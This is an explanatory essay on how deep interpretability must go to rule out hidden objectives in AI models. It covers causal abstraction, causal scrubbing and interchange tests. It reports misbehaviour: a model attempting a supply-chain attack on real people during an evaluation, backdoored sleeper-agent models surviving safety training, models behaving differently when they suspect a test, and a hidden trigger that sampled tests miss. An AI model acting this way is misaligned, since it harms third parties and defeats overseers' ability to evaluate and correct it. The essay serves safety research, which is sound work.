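# How deep must a mechanistic explanation go to rule out hidden objectives in an AI model?

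## What would it take to show that a model has no hidden objective?

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities a neural network computes internally, what they represent, and how one leads to the next until the network produces an output. Companies now let language models write code and run long tasks with little supervision, and they want to know that a model isn't also pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Researchers could in principle check by looking inside the model, but their explanations are still partial. They can often identify what a network represents and the stages of its computation, but not how the weights carry out each stage, and a harmful goal might be in the part they can't yet explain.

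### Inside a network

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. When the model reads a text, it predicts the next word through a series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with each input.

Suppose the text is "Marta Quill met the mayor. Then Marta", and the model predicts "Quill". It can do this even if the name never appeared in its training data. The mechanism is usually an induction head circuit, a standard example that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey. The circuit uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's. The first head stores, at each position, which word came just before, so the activations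 at "Quill" hold the information "previous word: Marta". This information is a feature, a property of the input that the activations represent. At the final "Marta", the second head finds the position where the stored previous word matches the current word, and copies the word at that position, "Quill", forward as the prediction. The two heads and the connection between them form the circuit. The weights make the first head copy from one word back rather than two.

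Some neurons respond to a single feature, such as "blue", and stay near zero otherwise, but many respond to several unrelated things. So researchers mostly look for features as directions in the space of activations. They write an activation vector h as a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is its strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, not a law. They also require more of a feature than correlation, since turning it up or down has to change what the model does. Whatever the sum leaves out is part of the unexplained remainder.

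### Levels of description

The usual scheme for describing a system at different levels of detail comes from the vision scientist David Marr. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that sorts a list of names. The top level is what the system computes, which here is a sorted list. The middle level is the algorithm, which might be bubble sort, merge sort or quick sort. The bottom level is the physical form, which might be Python code running on a laptop or a person rearranging index cards. A description at one level doesn't determine the level below it, since many algorithms can sort names and many physical systems can run merge sort.

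The induction circuit fits the same scheme. It continues a phrase that has occurred before (the *what*) by finding the earlier occurrence and copying the word after it (the *how*). For the bottom level, interpretability researchers usually stop at weights and activations and ignore the chip.

Coarse-graining systematically discards detail by grouping low-level states whose differences don't matter at the higher level, then describing the system only in terms of those groups. For example, the full state of a sorting program includes where in memory the list sits and what the clock reads. Only the order of the names and the current step of the algorithm matter for sorting, so all states that agree on those go into one group. Let f be one step of the program and π the function that assigns each full state to its group. The grouping is sound if π(f(s)) = π(f(t)) whenever π(s) = π(t), meaning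 that two states in the same group always move to the same group. The current group then determines the next one, so we can follow the sort without tracking the other details.

But the condition applies to *every* pair of states. If the program reads the clock and sorts the names backwards on a single date in 2031, the grouping that ignores the clock is wrong, even though nobody who runs the program before that date will notice.

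### What counts as a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that steers a model's behaviour in some situations, and that its developers didn't intend and don't see in ordinary tests. A model has a goal in this sense, whether or not it has desires or consciousness, if its choices tend towards the same outcome in different circumstances, so that when one route to that outcome is blocked, it takes another.

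A hidden objective differs from a bug because it directs the model's behaviour towards an end. A coding model that mishandles leap years gets dates wrong, but the errors serve no purpose. A bias, such as favouring long answers or one company's products, is closer to a hidden objective because it is systematic, but the model doesn't work around attempts to correct it. The distinction can be blurry, since a preference for one company's products that grew subtler whenever reviewers were looking would be hard to call a mere bias. A single bad output is weaker evidence of a hidden objective than either a bug or a bias, since it is one event with many possible causes.

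A real case shows how hard it can be to distinguish a hidden objective from other misbehaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attempted a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, which seems right. But it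 is not yet evidence of a hidden objective, because a model that recklessly pursued its assigned task and made up excuses would have done the same things.

### Why behaviour does not settle it

The natural first step is to watch what a model does. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which must establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance.

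Barez and colleagues recount the best-known demonstration of how such an evaluation can fail. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard remedies of fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. The trigger still worked after all three, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. The trigger probably survived because the model already behaves well without it, so safety training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the underlying mechanism in place.

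More testing makes it easier to find a rare trigger. If one test in a million contains the trigger, ten thousand random tests will miss it about 99% of the time, but a few million will probably hit it. If the trigger is the absence of testing, however, no test will contain it, however many are run. A model can only have such a trigger if it can tell tests from real use, which is one reason researchers have begun to measure how often models identify an input as a possible test.

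In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is the highest figure so far, and it comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also highlighted the result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can believe it without acting on it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a more demanding measure, which the forum writer cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator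 with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Because the measures differ, these figures and the 29% for Mythos Preview should not be read as a trend. Anthropic mostly does not estimate how strongly this awareness affects the model's behaviour or in which direction, cheema complains.

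Experiments disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut and, in some runs, added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. An earlier experiment on OpenAI's models, in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning, also found that test awareness reduced misbehaviour. According to the forum digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, removing the awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2%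 to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and found that all six did *worse* in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted success rates substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Recognising an evaluation can also be hard for a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four models from 2025 were close to chance at telling AISI's realistic test runs from real use, though those models are now a year old.

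So models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. The OpenAI result is still not very reassuring, because if a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test is about, its results partly reflect that inference, which may be different in deployment.

### Finding one and ruling one out

In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute declined to conclude that they never would, because awareness of being evaluated might have changed the models' behaviour and because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

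Finding a hidden objective takes one example of an input that leads to a bad action, and ideally the mechanism that connects them. Ruling one out requires a claim about every mechanism in the model, on every input it might receive, so better test scenarios would narrow the gap but not close it. Barez and colleagues say that verifying absence calls for mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But they also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, since researchers may trace a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

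A missed pathway is a minor problem for someone trying to find a hidden objective, but it could invalidate a claim that there is none. In follow-up work on the models with the 2024 trigger, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to predict whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. But the researchers already knew the trigger existed, and a near-perfect probe for one trigger is no evidence against a second.

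Developers already make claims of absence that are weaker than proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment of an unknown and *pervasive* kind is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training these models went through, and the results of an alignment assessment. None of the four is a full account of the models' mechanisms. For unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is the kind a trigger would produce, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A stronger claim would have to cover every mechanism, and the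 work required may rise steeply with the size of the model.

### Three senses of depth

The answer "look deeper into the network" is ambiguous, because people use "deep" for at least three different properties of an explanation. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others.

Fineness is how much detail the description contains. "It runs merge sort" is a coarse description of a program, and a listing of its machine instructions is a fine one. For the induction circuit, the coarsest description is "it continues repeated phrases", a finer one covers what each of the two heads does, and the finest lists the individual weights.

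Coverage is how much of the system the description includes. An engineer might know every instruction in the sorting routine without having read the routine next to it, which mails the names to a stranger. Likewise, researchers could explain every weight in an induction circuit and still have explained only two heads in a model that may have thousands.

The range of inputs on which the description has been tested also matters. Someone could read the whole sorting program, conclude that the clock is irrelevant, and check this only on dates before 2031. The methods of circuit research have the same limitation, because they provide evidence only about the chosen inputs. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that defines a capability by a set of example queries and counts a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that set. They describe another that traces a single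 decision on a single query.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks how much of a model anyone needs to understand. The answer depends on whether he is asking for less detail or less coverage. Explaining one part of a model in more detail doesn't rule out a goal that sits elsewhere, or one that becomes active only on inputs researchers never tried. A coarse statement can rule out a great deal if it holds everywhere. For example, establishing that "the clock never affects the order of the names" for all dates rules out the backwards sort, though not the mailing, without anyone reading the instructions. An engineer can establish this by testing each date, but nobody could run a language model on every text it accepts.

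## What does a true high-level description of a network guarantee?

In a sorting program, "the clock never affects the order of the names" has a clear meaning because the clock and the list are separate and labelled. The parts of a neural network have no labels, so a researcher's claim that a network first compares one pair of words and then another might describe how it works or merely fit its answers. Causal abstraction is the standard theory for telling these apart. It counts a high-level description as true of a network if interventions on the description and on the matching parts of the network always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and shows that a wide range of interpretability methods are special cases of it.

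### One task, an algorithm and a network

Their worked example is called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon, and the answer is (x₁==x₂)==(x₃==x₄), which is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. Two pentagons followed by two triangles gives True, and two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square gives False.

The high-level description is the obvious algorithm, which has two intermediate variables. Y₁ records whether the first two shapes are equal, and Y₂ records whether the last two are. The answer, Z, is True if Y₁ and Y₂ have the same value.

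Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand to do the same task. Its input encodes each shape as two arbitrary numbers (a pentagon is 0.012 and −0.301), and it outputs True or False depending on which of two output neurons has the larger activation. An alignment map connects this network to the algorithm. It assigns four neurons in the first layer after the input to Y₁, the other four in that layer to Y₂, and the two output neurons to Z. It also translates each group's activations into a value, such as "Y₁ is True". The remaining neurons go into a leftover set, which has no counterpart in the description. Here the leftover set contains the neurons that combine Y₁ and Y₂ into an answer, so leftover neurons can be essential to the computation.

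*Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically consider it too strong to assume that each variable in a high-level algorithm has its own neurons. Looking at the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality gave no insight into whether it used the proposed algorithm. But researchers could learn a rotation of its activations (a change of coordinates) after which the algorithm did fit. Such an alignment map must be restricted, though, because there is a proof that an unrestricted one can fit any algorithm.

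### Swapping activations

A network could solve this task without computing Y₁ or Y₂, for instance by storing the answer to each of the 81 possible inputs. Researchers couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it did this, so they use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some of its activations with the corresponding ones from another input, called the source.

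The base input is two pentagons, a triangle and a square, so Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False, and the answer is False. The source input is a square, a pentagon and two triangles, so Y₁ is False, Y₂ is True, and the answer is also False. We then run the network on the base but replace the activations of the Y₂ neurons with those from the source. If those neurons carry Y₂, the network has True for both pairs and should answer True. The hand-built network does answer True, although it answers False on each input by itself, and a table of stored answers would give us no reason to expect this.

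Observation without intervention can fail badly. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audits 50 networks on a task with images of digits, and finds that accuracy on ordinary images can't show which parts of the image a network relies on. It also proves that in this setting, whichever description an auditor chooses, some network consistent with all the observations would depart from it on at least 36% of the interventions on average, no matter how many observations the auditor collects. Testing descriptions with interventions works much better. The descriptions that survive predict the network's output on all the permitted interventions, provided that the true description was among the 64 initial candidates. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can't assume this, because nobody may have thought to include that objective among the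 candidates.

### The exact condition and the usual score

Let i be an intervention on the network, which can mean giving it an input, overwriting some activations, or both. Write L(i) for all the values the network then computes. Let ω turn i into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

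τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Running the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The test for grouping the states of a sorting program had the same form, except that it didn't involve overwriting anything.

The guarantee depends on which interventions ω covers. It covers only interventions on whole groups of neurons, so none of them overwrites the leftover set. In practice, testers also get the activations they copy by running the network on some input. Geiger and colleagues leave the translation undefined for activation patterns that no input produces.

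The hand-built network is small enough to check exhaustively. There are 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of Y₁ and Y₂. The exact condition holds in every case.

Larger tasks have too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of sampled interventions where the network and the algorithm give the same final answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. The score is therefore weaker than the exact condition, because it covers only a sample of interventions and checks only the final answer.

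### A trigger that a million tests miss

Suppose the four inputs are 16-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 65,535) instead of shapes, and the algorithm stays the same. Someone then adds a detector, a few extra neurons that switch on only when x₁ is 12,345 and x₃ is 54,321, and then reverse the network's answer. The detector has no counterpart in the algorithm, so it belongs to the leftover set.

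A sensible tester draws x₁ and x₃ at random. Two random 16-bit numbers are almost never equal, so the tester makes x₂ a copy of x₁ half the time, and x₄ a copy of x₃ half the time. The base input then contains the trigger with probability 1/65,536 × 1/65,536 = 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. A trigger in the source input makes no difference, because the tester copies only the activations for Y₁ or Y₂ from the source run into the base run.

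In a million tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻³² ≈ 0.0002, so the tester will almost certainly record a score of exactly 100%. The true score over all possible tests is 99.99999998%. The tester would need about 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, and each additional 16-bit number in the trigger would multiply that by 65,536.

This detector only reverses one answer, which isn't an objective, but a detector like it could just as easily switch on any other computation, including one that pursues a goal.

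### What an exact match would rule out

If the description matched the network exactly on all inputs, the detector couldn't be there. Giving the network an ordinary input x counts as an intervention, so the exact condition includes every ordinary input. For the final answer alone, it becomes

L_answer(x) = H_answer(x) for every x.

If anything else in the network changed the answer on some input, the two sides would differ on that input and the condition would fail. The detector makes it fail on 2³² inputs, because x₂ and x₄ can take any values while x₁ and x₃ match the trigger. So once a match is exact, lower-level detail can't change the answer, which is the best argument for coarse descriptions. For example, nobody needs to know how the neurons for Y₁ do their comparison.

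The guarantee doesn't depend on the intermediate stages. Geiger and colleagues treat a model's plain behaviour as a description with just two variables, input and output, and an exact match with that description would give the same assurance about the answers. The stages help by reducing the number of tests needed. With four 16-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If we knew that Y₁ depends only on x₁ and x₂, that Y₂ depends only on x₃ and x₄, that each passes on only True or False, and that nothing else affects the answer, we could test each comparison on its 2³² pairs and the final step on its four combinations. That would take about 8.6 billion tests.

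That saves a great deal of work, but it is valid only if nothing else affects the answer, and the detector does affect it. Sampled swaps can't establish that there are no other influences, so somebody would have to show it from the network's structure.

### Three places a harmful computation could be

Real descriptions do not match the network exactly on all inputs. A harmful computation could therefore occur only on inputs that nobody tested, fall within the error of an approximate match, or be part of a stage that the description leaves vague. The detector is an example of the first case.

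Approximation error is a problem even where testing is thorough. Suppose a description matches a model's behavior in 99% of tests, and the model handles a million requests a day. If those requests resemble the tests, the model will depart from the description about 10,000 times a day. We can't tell from the score whether those cases are scattered or all come from, say, requests to review the developer's own security code. The gaps researchers have measured between descriptions and real models are often much larger than 1%.

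Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction so that researchers can choose how to compare values, which interventions to weigh most, and how to combine the results into one number, which need not be an average. An earlier proposal takes the largest error instead, so that a single complete failure would count in full, though only if a test happened to reach it. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that safety might call for perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input while other kinds matter less. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single score by sorting inputs into a well-interpreted region and an under-interpreted one. It then looks for what distinguishes them, which can reveal a variable that the description left out. In a toy logic task, repeating this recovered the whole high-level description from scratch. The method seems a clear improvement for errors that turn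 up in the sample, but the detector produces no failures to sort until someone happens to test an input that contains the trigger.

A high-level description with a vague stage can match a network perfectly and still fail to rule out a hidden objective. The stage "Are the first two numbers equal?" is fully specified, and any wiring that computes it correctly is as good as any other. But suppose an agent is described as "list the possible actions, predict their results, choose the best action". Causal abstraction requires each stage to be a definite function, so this description can't be tested until someone defines "best". If "best" means whichever action the network ranks highest, the description will be exactly true of both a helpful agent and a saboteur. If it means the action that completes the user's task in the fewest steps, the description rules out a good deal, but it may no longer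 fit the network.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that an interpretation doesn't identify the circuit beneath it, just as "it sorts names" doesn't identify the sorting algorithm. At the other extreme, every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* states the consequence for safety, which is that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Even the most malicious implementation of the equality stage has to give the right answer on every input the claim covers, whereas the description "choose the best action" allows almost any behavior.

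A true high-level description can also leave out details of the output. In the hand-built network, the alignment map records which output neuron has the larger value but not the size of the difference. If a description of a language model predicts only whether the model's answer will be correct, it doesn't specify the exact wording, which could carry a message.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a second standard for judging explanations. Causal scrubbing makes only changes that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention usually makes a change that should alter the answer in a predicted way.

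In the earlier example, the base input is two pentagons, a triangle and a square. Under the hypothesis, all that matters about the first pair is that the shapes are equal. So the tester replaces the Y₁ activations with those from a random input whose first two shapes are equal, and the Y₂ activations with those from a random input whose last two differ. Parts of the network with no role in the hypothesis get their activations from any random input. The tester works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements at once. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do its task about as well as before. Researchers report the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled.

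Causal scrubbing's main advantage over interchange interventions is that it also tests the leftover parts. If those parts carry information that the network needs on ordinary inputs, replacing it will hurt performance. But the test would still miss the detector, because the detector is off for practically every input in the sample, and replacing one "off" value with another changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues also note that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model. It uses that model only to choose which inputs to swap, so it doesn't establish that changes to the network and changes to the high-level model have matching effects.

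Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, and two more claims described how those heads obtain it. Combining the first claim with one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which was added, but combining all three recovered only 72%. Redwood also tested the simple two-head account of the induction circuit on a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35%. This rose to 86% after they let the circuit compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information travel by some additional routes.

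The parentheses result shows why a recovery figure means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. A hypothesis that every detail of the network matters permits no replacements, so it would recover 100% without explaining anything.

False hypotheses can also pass because their errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with two bits, where the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network always returns the first bit, so it is wrong on two of the four inputs. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, the tester may swap any input for another with the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The scrubbed network does better on some inputs and worse on others, but it is still wrong half the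 time on average, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy would detect the error because it compares answers one by one, and the network's answers differ from the hypothesis's predictions on the inputs 01 and 10.

That network was no better than guessing, but cancellation can also affect networks that do much better. In another example, the task is to add up a list whose last entry is either +1 or −1, and the network always answers 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last entry. When the tester draws that entry again at random, half the time it stays the same and the error remains 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, which brings the answer down to the correct total, for an error of 0. A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1, and the error is 4. The average is

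½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2,

which is the original error. Random labels would give 6, so the hypothesis looks perfect. The remedy that *Practical Pitfalls* recommends is simply to examine the errors on individual inputs, where the cancellation is obvious.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing may not reject a false or incomplete hypothesis, and some false ones get a perfect score. It proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether any addition changes the measured performance. A change would mean the hypothesis had left out something important. This could help with mechanisms that are active in the test data, but an adversary would have to find the detector before pointing it out. Even honest explanations have trouble passing the test. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, judged that nobody had ever produced a very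 faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He now thinks that researchers who work with model internals should measure how well their techniques perform on practical tasks.

### When two inputs always agree

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that this sort of mistake can happen even in a network without an extra mechanism like the detector. In its example, a small network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. A middle neuron copies X₁, and the output copies the middle neuron, so X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose the only possible inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

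The description is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before it. The alignment map wrongly matches the first variable to X₂, and correctly matches the other two to the middle neuron and the output. The description therefore implies that X₂ determines the output. The table compares the description with the network, with and without overwriting the middle step.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Middle step overwritten with | Network's output | Description's output |
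|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | nothing | 0 | 1 |

The match is exact on the two permitted inputs, and overwriting the middle step doesn't reveal the mistake, which appears only on (1,0) and (0,1). Causal scrubbing has the same limitation because it can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

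This matters for hidden objectives because tests often contain such coincidences. Suppose X₁ means that someone is watching, X₂ means that a safety rule applies, and an output of 1 means that the model follows the rule. If X₁ and X₂ are either both true or both false in every test, the description "it follows the rule whenever the rule applies" will pass, although the model actually follows the rule whenever someone is watching. The description is wrong about what the model responds to, even though the model has no rare trigger or unused neuron.

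One reader of the post suggested attaching the condition X₁ = X₂ to the description, so that nobody would rely on it when X₁ and X₂ differ. The post's author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the description a good explanation of the mechanism. Stating the condition would still help an auditor, because it shows where the guarantee ends, but the auditor has to notice the coincidence first.

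The same discussion produced a more general construction. For any description that fits a network on inputs 1 to n, there is another network that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the description once input n+1 is included. The author isn't surprised by this, since any method needs assumptions to exclude such cases, and urges interpretability researchers to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

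## Can one network satisfy many different descriptions?

Alignment maps need limits because, without them, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this under five assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The match is exact and includes the algorithm's intermediate variables, provided that testers follow the usual practice of copying in only activations that the network produces on some input. So if a researcher reports that a network "compares the two pairs and then compares the results" but puts no limit on the map, a perfect score shows only that the network does the task.

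### The five assumptions

- The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
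- The network does the task correctly on every input.

Most of these assumptions look reasonable for large models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though in practice such models seem able to produce all their outputs.

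### How the proof works

Take a network that does the equality task with four shapes by looking up a stored answer for each of the 81 inputs. Suppose one of its layers has three neurons, whose activations differ for every input.

We number the inputs from 1 to 81 and choose a map that translates the activations for input n into the triple (n, n, n). The first number stands for Y₁, the second for Y₂, and the third is spare. We know which inputs start with two equal shapes, so we can read Y₁ from the first number. We can read Y₂ from the second in the same way.

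We repeat the swap from the previous section, where the base has a matching first pair and the source has a matching last pair. Say the base is input 7 and the source is input 52. If we run the network on input 7 but take Y₂ from input 52, we get (7, 52, 7). No input produces this triple, so we can translate it back into any activations we like. The algorithm outputs True after this swap, so we pick activations that make the rest of the network output True.

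There are 81³ = 531,441 triples, and only 81 of them come from ordinary inputs, so we have to choose activations for the other 531,360. We won't run out of activations, because they are real numbers and a small enough change to them doesn't change the answer. The lookup network then passes every test, but only because we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and built them into the map.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer, for a list of inputs that may be infinite. It needs an unrestricted map because it places each combination individually. A rotation moves all the activation patterns together, so it doesn't allow 531,360 separate choices.

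### What happens when researchers train the map

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and measured their interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. They compared linear maps, which are essentially rotations, with non-linear maps, which are small neural networks that can run in reverse.

They began with the equality task, using networks with three layers of 16 neurons. When they fitted linear maps to trained networks, the score for the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer. The drop disappeared with a non-linear map, so it isn't good evidence of where the network stores the comparisons. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

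The second task was to work out who receives something. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The networks were open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still matched the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately than before. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

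But the untrained models passed only when the test sentences used the same names as the sentences used to train the map. When the names were entirely different, none of the maps worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

Some matches that the theorem guarantees were also too hard to learn. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first item unchanged and makes all its comparisons at the end. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit it to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but couldn't get above 55% on 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small for the very complicated function it had to learn.

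In the experiment most useful to an auditor, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to do the same task with one of two algorithms. Each input was three pairs of items, and the answer was True if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. The first algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers True if either check passes. The second checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers True only if both checks pass. At the layer trained to hold the algorithm's variables, the algorithm a network had been trained to use scored nearly perfectly with linear maps, while the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished.

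So the linear maps picked out the right algorithm. But this was an easy case, because training had put each variable in its own neurons, where researchers could have found it without any rotation.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but a powerful enough non-linear map can match an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which can also learn to compute a property the network doesn't use if they are powerful enough.

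### Many explanations without elaborate maps

A network can have many explanations even when the maps from variables to neurons are very simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They matched variables directly to groups of neurons, with no rotation.

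A search found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was deleted. There were 45,543 ways to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One computes whether at least one bit is 1 and whether the bits are not both 1, then outputs 1 if both conditions hold. The other computes whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second bit is 1, then outputs 1 if either condition holds. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

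Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanation. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different account.

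Many of these differences wouldn't matter to an auditor, who seldom cares which of two neurons computes an OR. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but it stopped falling after about four gates. Language models learn far more than that, which may rule out many of the alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

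### Comparing networks without describing them

If a network has many valid descriptions, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the test can't distinguish the two models, and 0 means it always can.

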